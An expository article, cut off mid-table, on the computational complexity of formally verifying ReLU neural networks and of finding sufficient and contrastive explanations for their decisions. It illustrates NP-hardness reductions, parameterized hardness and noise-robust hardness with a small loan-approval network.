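# Formal verification of neural networks and the computational complexity of explaining their decisions

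## Networks, verification queries and measures of computational difficulty

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, which a training procedure sets so that the function fits a body of examples. Formally verifying a network means either proving that no input in a given range leads to a forbidden output or finding an input that does. Formally explaining one of its decisions means proving which features of the input force the decision, or which would have to change to reverse it.

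Formal verification and formal explanation both aim to provide guarantees that older methods lack. Testers can run a network on millions of inputs, and attackers can search for inputs on which it fails, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, point out that neither can guarantee the absence of errors. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, make a similar complaint about the popular tools for explaining decisions, most of which are heuristics with no proof that they pick out the right features. Proof takes more computation than testing, and much of the research on both subjects concerns how much more. This research uses computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much computation they take to solve.

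### ReLU networks and the loan example

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) network is a stack of layers. The first layer holds the input, one number for each feature. A unit in any later layer multiplies each number from the previous layer by a constant (a weight), then adds up the products and another constant (the bias) to get a number z. Units in the hidden layers, which lie between the input and the output, then apply the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Output units usually output z unchanged.

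Sälzer and Lange call a hidden unit active on a given input when its z is at least 0, and inactive otherwise. Fixing which units are active reduces the network to weighted sums of the features, and a computer can answer most questions about those quickly. But a network with k hidden units can have as many as 2ᵏ patterns of active and inactive units, and most of the difficulty in this subject comes from the number of patterns.

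A classifier is a network together with a rule that turns its output into a class. With several classes, the network usually has one output per class, and the rule picks the class with the greatest output. With two classes, a single output and a threshold are enough. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) uses this two-class setup.

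The running example is a two-class network small enough to work by hand. A bank scores each loan applicant on four features, x₁ to x₄, each a number between 0 and 1. The network has two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x₃ + x₄ − 1)

The bank approves the loan when h₁ + h₂ is at least 1/2. Each hidden unit is positive only when its two features add up to more than 1, so a high score on one feature of a pair adds nothing to the output if the other is 0. The applicant in this example has the best possible scores, (1, 1, 1, 1). Both hidden units equal 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the output is 2, well above the threshold, and the bank approves. It would also approve (1, 1, 0, 0), whose output is 1, but refuse (1, 0, 1, 0), whose output is 0.

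### Verification queries and robustness

A verification query consists of a network N, a constraint P on its input and a constraint Q on its output. The problem is to decide whether some input x satisfies P while the output N(x) satisfies Q. Sälzer and Lange call this the reachability problem and let P and Q each be a list of linear inequalities that must all hold, which is enough for most purposes.

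Q normally describes an output the user does not want. A "yes" therefore means that the network can produce that output, and it comes with a witness, an input that meets both constraints. A "no" means that no input in the range P describes produces it. Verification programs report "yes" as SAT, for "satisfiable", and "no" as UNSAT, for "unsatisfiable".

Many queries concern local robustness. Take an input v that the network puts in class c, and a distance ε. The network is robust within ε at v if no input within distance ε of v receives a different class. An input that breaks this condition is an adversarial example. To turn the definition into a query, let P require every feature xᵢ to lie between vᵢ − ε and vᵢ + ε, which takes two inequalities per feature, and let Q require a class other than c. For two classes that makes one query. For m classes, "other than c" means that at least one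 of the m − 1 rivals scores as high as c, and a list of inequalities that must all hold cannot express "at least one". So the user poses m − 1 queries, one for each rival, and the network is robust if every one of them comes back "no". (This counts a tie as a failure.)

For the applicant (1, 1, 1, 1) and ε = 0.4, the query in full is as follows. Are there numbers x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, each between 0.6 and 1, such that

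ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₃ + x₄ − 1) < 1/2 ?

The features cannot exceed 1, so only the lower limits matter. The answer is yes, and (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6) is a witness. Each hidden unit is then 0.2 and the output is 0.4, so the bank refuses. With ε = 0.3 the answer is no, because each pair of features adds up to at least 1.4, which makes each hidden unit at least 0.4 and the output at least 0.8. The threshold is ε = 3/8, where the lowest-scoring applicant in range scores exactly 1/2 and still gets the loan.

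Whether a decision counts as robust depends on how one measures distance. The query above limits how far each feature may move and lets all of them move at once. Barceló and colleagues instead count the features that differ, however large the differences. By that measure, the bank's decision is robust to any single change, because changing a feature in one pair leaves the other pair's hidden unit at 1, but two changes, one in each pair, can reverse it. Robustness also does not imply correctness, since a network that approved every applicant would be perfectly robust.

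### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that tries to answer verification queries. It is sound if whatever it declares safe is safe. It is complete if, given enough time, it answers every query.

One way to build a sound verifier that needs little computation is to track only the range of values each unit can take. Suppose the bank wants to know whether it ever refuses an applicant with x₂ = x₄ = 1 and x₁ + x₃ ≥ 1. For such applicants h₁ equals x₁ and h₂ equals x₃, so the output is at least 1 and no refusal is possible. The range-tracking verifier computes only that h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so the output could be as low as 0. It returns "unknown" because the ranges don't record that x₁ and x₃ cannot both be small. The verifier is therefore sound but incomplete. With random testing, any refused applicant found is a real one, but no number of samples can prove the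 network safe.

A complete verifier has to account for every pattern of active and inactive units, and the crudest method checks them one by one. Within one pattern everything is linear, so finding the lowest possible output is a linear program, the minimisation of a weighted sum under linear inequalities, which can be solved in a reasonable time. If the lowest output over all patterns is at least 1/2, the bank never refuses anyone in the range; otherwise the input that produces it is a witness. The loan network requires four linear programs, but a network with 300 hidden units could require about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Sälzer and Lange note that it follows that verification is quick for networks in which the number of ReLU units stays below some fixed bound, however many features there are.

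### Classes of problems

Complexity theorists measure an algorithm's running time against the size of its input, which here includes the network. Barceló and colleagues define the network's size as the number of bits needed to write all its weights and biases, which they assume are rational numbers. An algorithm counts as quick if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size.

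| Class | Which problems belong to it | Example with the bank's network | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | An algorithm finds the answer in polynomial time | Does the bank approve (1, 1, 0, 0)? | Yes; the output is 1 |
| NP | Every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly | Does the bank refuse anyone whose features are all at least 0.6? | Yes; (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6) |
| coNP | Every "no" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly | Does the bank approve everyone whose features are all at least 0.7? | Yes; a "no" would have come with a refused applicant |
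| Σ₂ᵖ | There is a choice such that, for every response, a quickly checkable condition holds | Can an applicant set x₁ and x₂ so that the bank approves whatever x₃ and x₄ are? | Yes; x₁ = x₂ = 1 |
| #P | The answer is a number: how many short proofs there are | Of the 16 applicants whose features are all 0 or 1, how many does the bank approve? | 7 |

Each example illustrates a general problem in which the network can be any size. All five are trivial to solve for the loan network itself.

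NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly, even if finding a solution may be slow. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle, which can take a long time to solve but only seconds to check. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone can check a proposed group, but nobody knows a much faster way to find one than trying every group.

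A reduction is a quick translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer. Rewriting a robustness question as a verification query, as above, is a reduction. If problem A translates into problem B, then B is at least as hard as A, since any quick method for B would give a quick method for A. To show that verification is hard, one therefore has to translate a hard problem into verification, because translating verification into a hard problem would not show this.

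A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to the one in "complete verifier". The standard NP-complete problem is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. The formula consists of clauses joined by "and", and each clause is an "or" of three variables or their negations. Verifying ReLU networks, the Facebook problem and tens of thousands of other problems are also NP-complete, so a quick algorithm for one of them would yield a quick algorithm for all.

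An oracle is an imaginary subroutine that answers any question from some class in a single step. Suppose the bank wants the largest ε within which its decision on (1, 1, 1, 1) is robust. It can ask an NP oracle whether an adversarial example exists at ε = 1/2 (yes), then at 1/4 (no), then at 3/8 (no), then at 7/16 (yes), and after ten such calls it knows this ε to within a thousandth. In practice a verifier answers these questions and every call takes time, so it makes sense to count the calls.

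Barceló and colleagues use a second definition of Σ₂ᵖ, as the class of problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve in polynomial time with an NP oracle. The two definitions are equivalent. To solve a problem of the first form, the machine guesses a choice, asks the oracle whether any response defeats it, and accepts if none does. Complexity theorists strongly believe that each of P, NP and Σ₂ᵖ is strictly larger than the one before. They also widely believe that #P is harder than Σ₂ᵖ, although comparing the two takes some care because #P problems have numbers as answers and Σ₂ᵖ problems have yes or no.

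### Short proofs of failure, and none known for safety

A single violating input proves that a network breaks a rule, because an auditor can run the network once on that input and check the output. The proof is short only if the input is short to write down, and when features are real numbers, every violating input could conceivably have infinitely many digits. Sälzer and Lange proved that with linear constraints, if any input violates the rule, a short one does. Fixing a violating input's pattern of active and inactive units gives a linear program with rational coefficients. If such a program has an optimal solution, it has one whose length is at most polynomial in the length of the program.

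No known form of proof stays short for every safe network, although particular cases can be easy, and proving the loan network safe at ε = 0.3 took only a couple of lines. Going through the patterns one by one does yield a proof, but it may be exponentially long. If there were a general method for writing short safety proofs, it would also supply short proofs for the "no" answers of every problem in NP, because verification is NP-complete. NP would then equal coNP, which few complexity theorists expect. The belief that Σ₂ᵖ is larger than NP is equivalent to the belief that NP and coNP differ, because NP equals Σ₂ᵖ exactly when NP equals coNP.

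### What a hardness result assumes

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. This doesn't establish how hard the problem is for a particular network, or for the kinds of networks people train. Fortnow remarks that even if P ≠ NP, solvers could "work just fine on the problems we actually care about". Conversely, even if P = NP, the algorithm that proves it might be too slow to use.

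The claim also depends on P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. In late November 2026, AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue that had been open since the 1970s. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*) responded by raising his confidence in P ≠ NP from 95% to 96%, and a day later, as Basu and Sabin report, he wrote that he felt a proof was "not far". On 3 December, Fortnow described the question as open and said that he believed P ≠ NP but did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. Such a proof would make the NP-hardness results unconditional. It would not by itself show that short safety proofs are impossible, because that requires NP ≠ coNP, a stronger statement that implies P ≠ NP and is also unproved.

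One stronger assumption has fallen. The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time at least 2^(cn) on formulas with n variables, for some fixed c above 0. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a refutation in OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) appeared the next day with an independent one. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports a simpler 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass. Fortnow gives OpenAI's running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026): apart from a polynomial factor, it is

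$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which refutes the hypothesis, but the running time is still far from polynomial. NP-completeness results are unaffected because they never depended on ETH. Results of the form "this problem takes exponential time unless ETH fails" now rest on a false premise, though Fortnow notes that their conclusions may still be true.

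The new algorithm also does not make networks easier to verify. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's parameters that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes any formula that fits in a computer's memory. Even in theory, the speedup does not extend to all of NP, because translating another problem into 3-SAT can multiply the number of variables. The increase is likely to be large for ReLU networks, since a straightforward translation needs variables for the arithmetic on every weight, and a network with k hidden units can have on the order of k² weights. Trying the 2ᵏ patterns of active and inactive units one at a time would therefore be faster than running the algorithm on the translated formula.

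## Why verifying a neural network is hard

Verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which means that it is both in NP and NP-hard. Guy Katz and colleagues claimed to prove both in 2017, in the paper that introduced Reluplex, an early complete verifier for ReLU networks. The result was correct, but Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found a gap in each half of the proof and repaired both.

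### Guessing which units are active

To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues proposed guessing an input, running the network on it and checking the two constraints. This works only if a short input always suffices, which they did not prove. Sälzer and Lange avoided this problem by instead guessing which hidden units are active.

That guess takes one bit per hidden unit. Each unit has a variable y for its output, and z is its weighted sum of the previous layer's variables, plus its bias. A hidden unit guessed to be active gets the constraints z ≥ 0 and y = z, and one guessed to be inactive gets z ≤ 0 and y = 0. Output units get y = z. Together with the input constraint P and the output constraint Q, these form a list of linear constraints about as long as the description of the network, and a computer can decide in polynomial time whether any numbers satisfy the whole list.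 If some do, the values of the input variables are a witness. Conversely, if the query has a witness, running the network on it shows which units are active, and the list for that pattern has a solution, so the pattern can serve as the short proof of a "yes".

Take the bank's query with ε = 0.4, which asks whether the bank refuses anyone whose features all lie between 0.6 and 1. The proof that it does consists of two bits, "h₁ active, h₂ active". A checker minimises h₁ + h₂ subject to h₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 1 ≥ 0, h₂ = x₃ + x₄ − 1 ≥ 0 and the limits on the features. The minimum is 0.4, which is below the threshold of 1/2. (The checker minimises because linear programs cannot contain strict inequalities such as "less than 1/2".)

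Katz and colleagues' original argument was also repairable. It lacked only a bound on the length of a witness, which Sälzer and Lange supplied in their longer 2022 paper. An extended version of the Reluplex paper that had appeared in the meantime still lacked the bound.

Many verifiers express the same guess as a variable b that must be 0 or 1. Suppose a unit's z always lies between −M and M. Sälzer and Lange describe an encoding that amounts to writing z = y − s, with y and s both at least 0, y ≤ M(1 − b) and s ≤ Mb. Setting b = 0 forces s = 0 and y = z, so the unit is active, while b = 1 forces y = 0. This gives a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of problem for which good software exists. The encoding needs a value for M, which may not exist if the query leaves some feature unbounded.

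### Translating a formula into a network

To prove NP-hardness, one turns any 3-SAT formula into a network and a query whose answer is "yes" exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Katz and colleagues built their networks from small components called gadgets, and Sälzer and Lange followed the same plan. The network's inputs stand for the formula's variables, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

| Gadget | Function | Behaviour |
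|---|---|---|
| not(a) | 1 − a | Swaps 0 and 1 |
| or(a, b, c) | 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) | For inputs of 0 and 1: 0 if all three are 0, otherwise 1 |
| and(a₁, …, aₘ) | a₁ + … + aₘ | For inputs of 0 and 1: m exactly when all of them are 1 |
| bool(a) | ReLU(1/2 − a) + ReLU(a − 1/2) − 1/2 | 0 exactly when a is 0 or 1 |

Consider the formula (A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C). Its network has three inputs a, b and c. The first clause becomes or(a, b, c) and the second becomes or(1 − a, b, 1 − c), which simplifies to 1 − ReLU(a − b + c − 1). The main output adds them up:

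y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) + 1 − ReLU(a − b + c − 1)

Three further outputs are bool(a), bool(b) and bool(c). The query is whether any real numbers a, b and c give y = 2 while the other three outputs are 0.

The input (1, 1, 0) gives y = 2 because both ReLU terms are 0, and the corresponding assignment, with A and B true and C false, satisfies the formula. The input (1, 0, 1) gives only y = 1 because the second ReLU term is 1. The corresponding assignment doesn't satisfy the formula because it makes every part of the second clause false.

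The general proof follows the same lines. If an assignment satisfies a formula with m clauses, the matching input of zeros and ones makes every "or" gadget output 1, so y = m. Conversely, suppose an input gives y = m and makes every "bool" gadget output 0. Then each input value is 0 or 1, so each "or" gadget outputs 0 or 1, and the outputs add up to m only if they are all 1. The input is therefore a satisfying assignment. The translation is quick because each variable and each clause adds only a few units.

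This construction includes linear units, which output their weighted sum unchanged, but hidden units in a ReLU network apply ReLU to that sum. Two ReLU units can replace each linear unit, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z.

### Why the original Boolean gadget failed

This proof depends on the "bool" gadget. Without it, every formula, even a contradictory one, would translate into a query whose answer is "yes", because the input that sets every variable to 1/2 would always pass. With that input, each variable or negated variable has the value 1/2, so the three in a clause add up to 3/2. Since this is more than 1, the "or" gadget outputs 1 for every clause.

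Katz and colleagues saw that they needed to exclude such inputs. Their gadget used a small constant ε and computed

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1)

They claimed that, for x between 0 and 1, the gadget's output lies between 0 and ε exactly when x is within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange refuted this with x = 2ε. If ε = 0.1, then x = 0.2 gives ReLU(−0.1) + ReLU(−0.7) = 0, which is in the allowed range even though 0.2 is not within 0.1 of 0 or 1. For every ε up to 1/2, every x between 0 and 1 produces an allowed output, so the all-halves input passes again and the original translation gives a "yes" for every formula.

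Sälzer and Lange's replacement computes |x − 1/2| − 1/2, which equals −x below 1/2 and x − 1 from 1/2 upwards, so it is 0 only at 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues fixed this half of the proof slightly differently in their extended version. Another published proof, by Ruan and colleagues, represented true and false by a number's sign and had a related problem. When a network adds up its inputs, the sign of the sum depends on their sizes as well as their signs. For example, −3 and −1 are both negative, but adding 2 to each gives −1 and 1.

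### How small a hard network can be

The network above has several hidden layers and several outputs, which leaves room to hope that simpler networks are easy to verify. Sälzer and Lange showed that one hidden layer and one output are enough for NP-hardness. They kept the inputs between 0 and 1 and merged the gadgets. For the example formula, the merged network computes

y = |a − 1/2| + |b − 1/2| + |c − 1/2| − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) − ReLU(a − b + c − 1)

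where each absolute value takes two ReLU units. Each absolute value is at most 1/2 and reaches 1/2 only at 0 or 1. Each ReLU term at the end subtracts a penalty if its clause is false. So y can reach 3/2 only at an input of zeros and ones that satisfies both clauses. The input (1, 1, 0) gives 3/2, (1, 0, 1) gives 1/2, and the all-halves input gives 0. A formula with n variables and m clauses needs 2n + m hidden units, and the query asks whether y can equal n/2.

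This is also a robustness query. Suppose a classifier assigns an input to one class if y is at least n/2 and to the other otherwise. The input with every feature equal to 1/2 has y = 0, and the inputs that differ from it by at most 1/2 in each feature are exactly those with all features between 0 and 1. An adversarial example therefore exists among these inputs if and only if the formula is satisfiable, so even the simplest local robustness question is NP-hard.

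Sälzer and Lange also proved hardness for networks whose weights and biases take only three values, −c, 0 and d, where c and d can be any positive rational numbers. The hardness therefore does not depend on convenient weights such as 1/2, which training would be unlikely to produce exactly. In this proof, the input value 1/c represents true and −d/c² represents false. A new gadget computes d − c·ReLU(−cx) − c·ReLU(dx), which is 0 only at those two values. With c = d = 1, this is 1 − |x|, and true and false become 1 and −1. So restricting a network to the weights −1, 0 and 1, as some designers do to save memory, does not make the general problem easy. If c = d and the constraints may relate several features to one another, the problem is hard even without zero weights.

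Limiting the connections does not help either. Verification stays hard if every unit receives at most two non-zero inputs.

All these constructions still rely on a particular range of inputs, or on constraints that pick out particular points. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) removed that reliance for networks with one hidden layer and one output. For a set S of allowed inputs and a threshold t, both fixed in advance, it is coNP-hard to decide whether the output stays at or below t everywhere in S. This holds for every t and every S that contains a ball, however small.

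Their proof starts from a problem about graphs. Each edge has a whole-number weight, possibly negative, and the question is whether one can split the nodes into two groups so that the edges running between the groups have a positive total weight. The network has one input per node and computes

φ(x) = the sum, over all edges {i, j}, of wᵢⱼ · |xᵢ − xⱼ|

For example, a graph might have three nodes, with weight 3 on the edge between nodes 1 and 2 and weight −2 on each of the other two edges. Separating node 1 from the other two nodes cuts one edge of weight 3 and one of weight −2, for a total of 1. The input (1, 0, 0) gives the same value, φ = 1.

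If any input makes φ positive, some input containing only 0s and 1s does too. An input x places each node i at position xᵢ on a line, and a cut point moving along the line splits the nodes into two groups at each position. The cut point separates nodes i and j over a stretch of length |xᵢ − xⱼ|, so φ(x) is the sum of the splits' totals, each multiplied by the length of the stretch where that split occurs. If φ(x) is positive, at least one of those splits has a positive total.

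The result extends to any S because the network has no biases. Multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, so if φ is positive anywhere, it is also positive at points arbitrarily close to the origin. Adding biases can then move the origin to any point of S, so checking a smaller neighbourhood does not make the worst case easier.

### Networks with few input features

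The constructions so far have one input for each variable in the formula or node in the graph. Networks with few inputs can be much easier to verify. Each unit in the first hidden layer switches between inactive and active at a flat boundary in the input space, and when that space has only a few dimensions, n boundaries divide it into far fewer than 2ⁿ regions. With two features, the boundaries are lines in a plane, and 300 lines make at most 45,151 regions, compared with about 2 × 10⁹⁰ conceivable patterns of active and inactive units. With four features, as in the loan example, the maximum is about 335 million regions.

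A network with d inputs and one hidden layer of n units has at most on the order of nᵈ regions. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, give an algorithm that lists the regions layer by layer and solves linear programs in each. With h hidden layers of at most n units, it takes about n^(hd) steps, up to a polynomial factor. This is polynomial time for any fixed number of inputs and layers, but the exponent grows with the number of inputs, and even a small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784.

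A better algorithm would run in time f(d) · N^c, where N is the length of the input and c is a constant that does not depend on d. Problems with such algorithms are called fixed-parameter tractable (FPT). The standard evidence that a problem has no such algorithm is W[1]-hardness. If a problem is W[1]-hard, a fixed-parameter algorithm for it would also give one for finding k people in a social network who are all friends with one another, with k as the parameter. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and experts doubt that one exists.

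Froese and colleagues proved that verification is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, even with a single hidden layer. They translate a version of the friends problem in which each person belongs to one of k teams, and the task is to choose one person from each team so that the people chosen are all friends with each other. The network has one input per team. Each person has a whole number, and setting a team's input to that number means choosing that person.

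The hidden units then produce two kinds of spike. For each team, the network adds a narrow spike of height 1 whenever the team's input is close to a member's number. For each pair of teams, it adds another spike whenever the sum of their two inputs is close to the sum of two friends' numbers. This works only if each sum can come from only one pair. If one team has the numbers 1 and 2 and the other has 4 and 8, the possible sums are 5, 6, 9 and 10, and each comes from a single pair. If the second team had 3 and 4 instead, a sum of 5 could come from either 1 and 4 or 2 and 3. Froese and colleagues therefore take the numbers from a Sidon set, a set of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum.

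The network's output is at most k + k(k − 1)/2, with 1 for each team and 1 for each pair of teams. It reaches this maximum exactly when a suitable group of friends exists. Otherwise, the output is always at least 1 lower.

Deeper networks are harder to verify. Theorists believe that the classes W[1], W[2], W[3] and so on are progressively harder, and Froese and colleagues showed that verifying a network with h hidden layers is W[h]-hard in the number of inputs. When the number of layers has no limit, even a network with a single input feature is NP-hard to verify.

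### After the fall of the exponential time hypothesis

Froese and colleagues used the same translation to draw a sharper conclusion. Assuming the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), no algorithm can verify these networks in f(d) · N^(o(d)) time, where o(d) stands for any exponent that grows more slowly than d. Listing the regions would then be close to the best possible method. But ETH was refuted less than two months after the date of their revised paper, 3 September 2026, so the paper's proof no longer establishes the bound.

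The W[1]-hardness is unaffected, since its proof does not use ETH. Its significance depends on FPT ≠ W[1], an assumption that plays the same role for these problems as P ≠ NP does for ordinary ones. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, explains that ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1] but that no one has proved the converse. The failure of ETH therefore removes one reason to believe FPT ≠ W[1] but does not refute it.

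The lost running-time bound can be recovered under a new assumption, Stefan Szeider's k × k Clique Hypothesis. Given k teams of k people each, the problem is to choose one person per team so that all those chosen are mutual friends. Trying every choice takes about kᵏ steps, and the hypothesis is that no algorithm solves the problem in 2^(o(k log k)) time. According to Molter, nobody knows how to refute the hypothesis with the new 3-SAT algorithms, because the direct ways to write the problem as a formula need either too many variables or clauses that grow too long. Szeider showed that, if the hypothesis holds, no algorithm can find k mutual friends among n people in f(k) · n^(o(k)) time. The translation by Froese and colleagues turns that search into a verification query with about k inputs, so a verifier running in f(d) · N^(o(d)) time would contradict the hypothesis.

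The recovered bound is less secure than the old one once seemed. ETH had gone unrefuted since 1999, whereas Szeider proposed the new hypothesis only after ETH had failed, partly because the new algorithms do not refute it.

An older assumption gives a bound in terms of hidden units. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose replacing ETH with Stearns and Hunt's Satisfiability Hypothesis from 1990. In its 3-SAT form, it holds that no algorithm solves formulas with n variables in 2^(n^(1−δ)) time for any fixed δ above 0. The new algorithms are consistent with this, because their exponents are smaller than n only by a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Brunner and colleagues show how to carry the hypothesis over to other problems by reductions that don't enlarge the instance much. Sälzer and Lange's reduction to a network with one hidden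 layer is of this kind, since the network has only 2n + m hidden units. So if the Satisfiability Hypothesis is true, no complete verifier can handle every network with k hidden units in 2^(k^0.99) steps, even allowing an extra polynomial factor. A verifier could still be faster than trying all 2ᵏ patterns, but it could not lower the exponent from k to any fixed smaller power of k on every network.

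### Adding random noise to the weights

Networks that encode formulas depend on exactly chosen weights. Trained networks have less regular weights, which suggests that the hard cases might disappear if the weights were changed slightly at random. Hard cases do disappear this way for the simplex method, a popular algorithm for linear programs. It takes exponential time on some carefully built examples, but Spielman and Teng showed that it is fast on average after a little random noise is added to any example. Their technique, smoothed analysis, lets an adversary choose the problem and then averages the running time over the noise.

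In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) studied verification when an adversary chooses a network with weights and biases between −1 and 1. Each weight and bias then receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, and is clipped and rounded. Soltanalian proved that no sound and complete verifier has polynomial expected running time on all such networks unless NP is contained in BPP. BPP is the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error, and few complexity theorists believe it contains NP.

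The proof uses a new translation of 3-SAT with four hidden units per clause. Three of the units each take the value v of one of the clause's literals (a variable or its negation) and compute ReLU(v − 1/2), which has weight 2/3 in the output. The fourth computes ReLU(L − 1/3), where L is the average of the three values, and its weight is −1.

When the inputs are zeros and ones and r of the clause's three literals are true, the three literal units together contribute r/3. The remaining unit subtracts (r − 1)/3 if r is at least 1, and nothing if r is 0. A true clause therefore adds 1/3 to the output, however many of its literals are true, and a false clause adds 0. Soltanalian also proved that rounding every input to 0 or 1 never lowers the output, so the network's maximum output over all inputs between 0 and 1 is one third of the largest number of clauses that any assignment satisfies.

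In an ordinary reduction, the best assignment for an unsatisfiable formula might violate just one clause. The maximum would then differ from that of a satisfiable formula by only 1/3, and in a large network the combined noise on thousands of weights could exceed that difference. Soltanalian avoids this with a theorem of Johan Håstad. It is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses, even if every formula is guaranteed to be one or the other.

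For m clauses, the network's maximum is then either m/3 or at most 3m/10. The query uses the threshold 19m/60, halfway between the two, which leaves a margin of m/60 (about 0.017m) on each side. The network has up to 14m + 4 weights and biases, so the effect of the noise also grows with m, but at this noise level the noise moves the output by at most about 0.009m on average, whatever the input. This is smaller than the margin at every network size, and the probability that the noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8). Anyone with a fast verifier for noisy networks could therefore solve 3-SAT by building the network, adding the noise and running the verifier.

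Soltanalian compared the two kinds of margin numerically by joining up to 128 copies of a small network and finding the noise level at which a guarantee of an unchanged answer held half the time. This level stayed near 0.0011 when the margin grew with the number of copies, but with a fixed margin it fell from 0.0012 for one copy to 0.0000085 for 128.

The theorem rules out one explanation of why verification might be easy in practice, that hard networks need perfectly tuned weights. It does not settle whether much larger noise would help, and it still lets an adversary choose the network before the noise is added. In practice, networks are not trained to encode contradictory formulas, and neither this theorem nor the earlier hardness results give the fraction of trained networks that are hard to verify. A trained network may have features that make verification easier. If most of its units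 stay active, or stay inactive, for all inputs in the range of a query, a verifier has only a few patterns left to check. Soltanalian lists this among the cases that the theorem does not exclude, along with monotone networks, a fixed number of inputs and safety margins that arise in training. Whether real networks have such features is an empirical question, and the answer can differ between queries on the same network.

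### Other activations, finite precision and transformers

The proof that verification is in NP extends to any activation function made of finitely many straight pieces. One guesses which piece applies to each unit instead of whether the unit is active. Sälzer and Lange note that this covers convolutional networks, the usual design for images, since their layers consist of such units. The proof also covers constraints that combine inequalities with "or" and "not", because the guess can include which alternative holds. They leave open the case of specifications that alternate between "there is" and "for all", as some questions about explanations do.

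The argument fails for smooth activations such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), because no pattern of units makes the network linear. It is not even clear that an algorithm can always give an answer, however long it runs. Isac, Zohar, Barrett and Katz proved in 2023 that whether such an algorithm exists is equivalent to a then-open question that Alfred Tarski had posed about the real numbers with exponentiation.

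Real computers store numbers with finitely many bits. If each number in a feedforward network takes 32 bits, for example, every input is short enough to guess and then check by running the network. This puts verification in NP, even for smooth activations. Verification can be harder under more general models of finite-precision arithmetic, and Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer show that it is PSPACE-complete in one such model. PSPACE contains every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, including all of NP and Σ₂ᵖ.

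Transformers, the networks behind current language models, add a further difficulty because they accept texts of varying length. A verifier may have to decide whether any text, however long, leads to a forbidden output. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange studied this question for transformer encoders, which read a text and classify it. They proved that no algorithm can answer it in general for the idealised encoders that theorists usually study. Fixed-width arithmetic makes the question decidable, but some versions are NEXPTIME-hard and so provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. If the text is also limited to a few thousand words, the problem can again be solved by guessing and checking, because a text that leads to the forbidden output is a short proof that anyone can check by running the model.

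## What sufficient and contrastive explanations are

In a verification query, the user fixes the range of inputs in advance, but explaining a decision requires searching for a range. A sufficient explanation is a set of features that determines the class as long as they keep their values, and a contrastive explanation is a set of features that can change the class when their values are free to vary. Both kinds have exact definitions, and anyone who knows all the explanations of one kind can work out all those of the other.

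### The two definitions

Suppose a network puts the input v in class c. Let the domain D be the set of all inputs under consideration. For the bank, D contains every applicant whose four features lie between 0 and 1.

A set S of features is a sufficient reason for the decision if

for every x in D: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then x is in class c.

A set C of features is a contrastive explanation if

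there is an x in D such that xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside C, and x is not in class c.

The bank approves the applicant (1, 1, 1, 1). Features 1 and 2 form a sufficient reason, because if x₁ and x₂ stay at 1, then h₁ is 1 and the output is at least 1, whatever x₃ and x₄ are. Features 1 and 3 do not form a sufficient reason, because the bank refuses (1, 0, 1, 0). This refusal also makes {2, 4} a contrastive explanation, since (1, 0, 1, 0) differs from (1, 1, 1, 1) only in features 2 and 4.

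In general, a set C is a contrastive explanation exactly when the features outside C are not a sufficient reason. They fail to be one exactly when some input agrees with v on all of them and yet receives a different class, and this is the definition of a contrastive explanation. So one can sort all 16 sets of features in the loan example by checking each set once:

| Number of features | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive explanations |
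|---|---|---|
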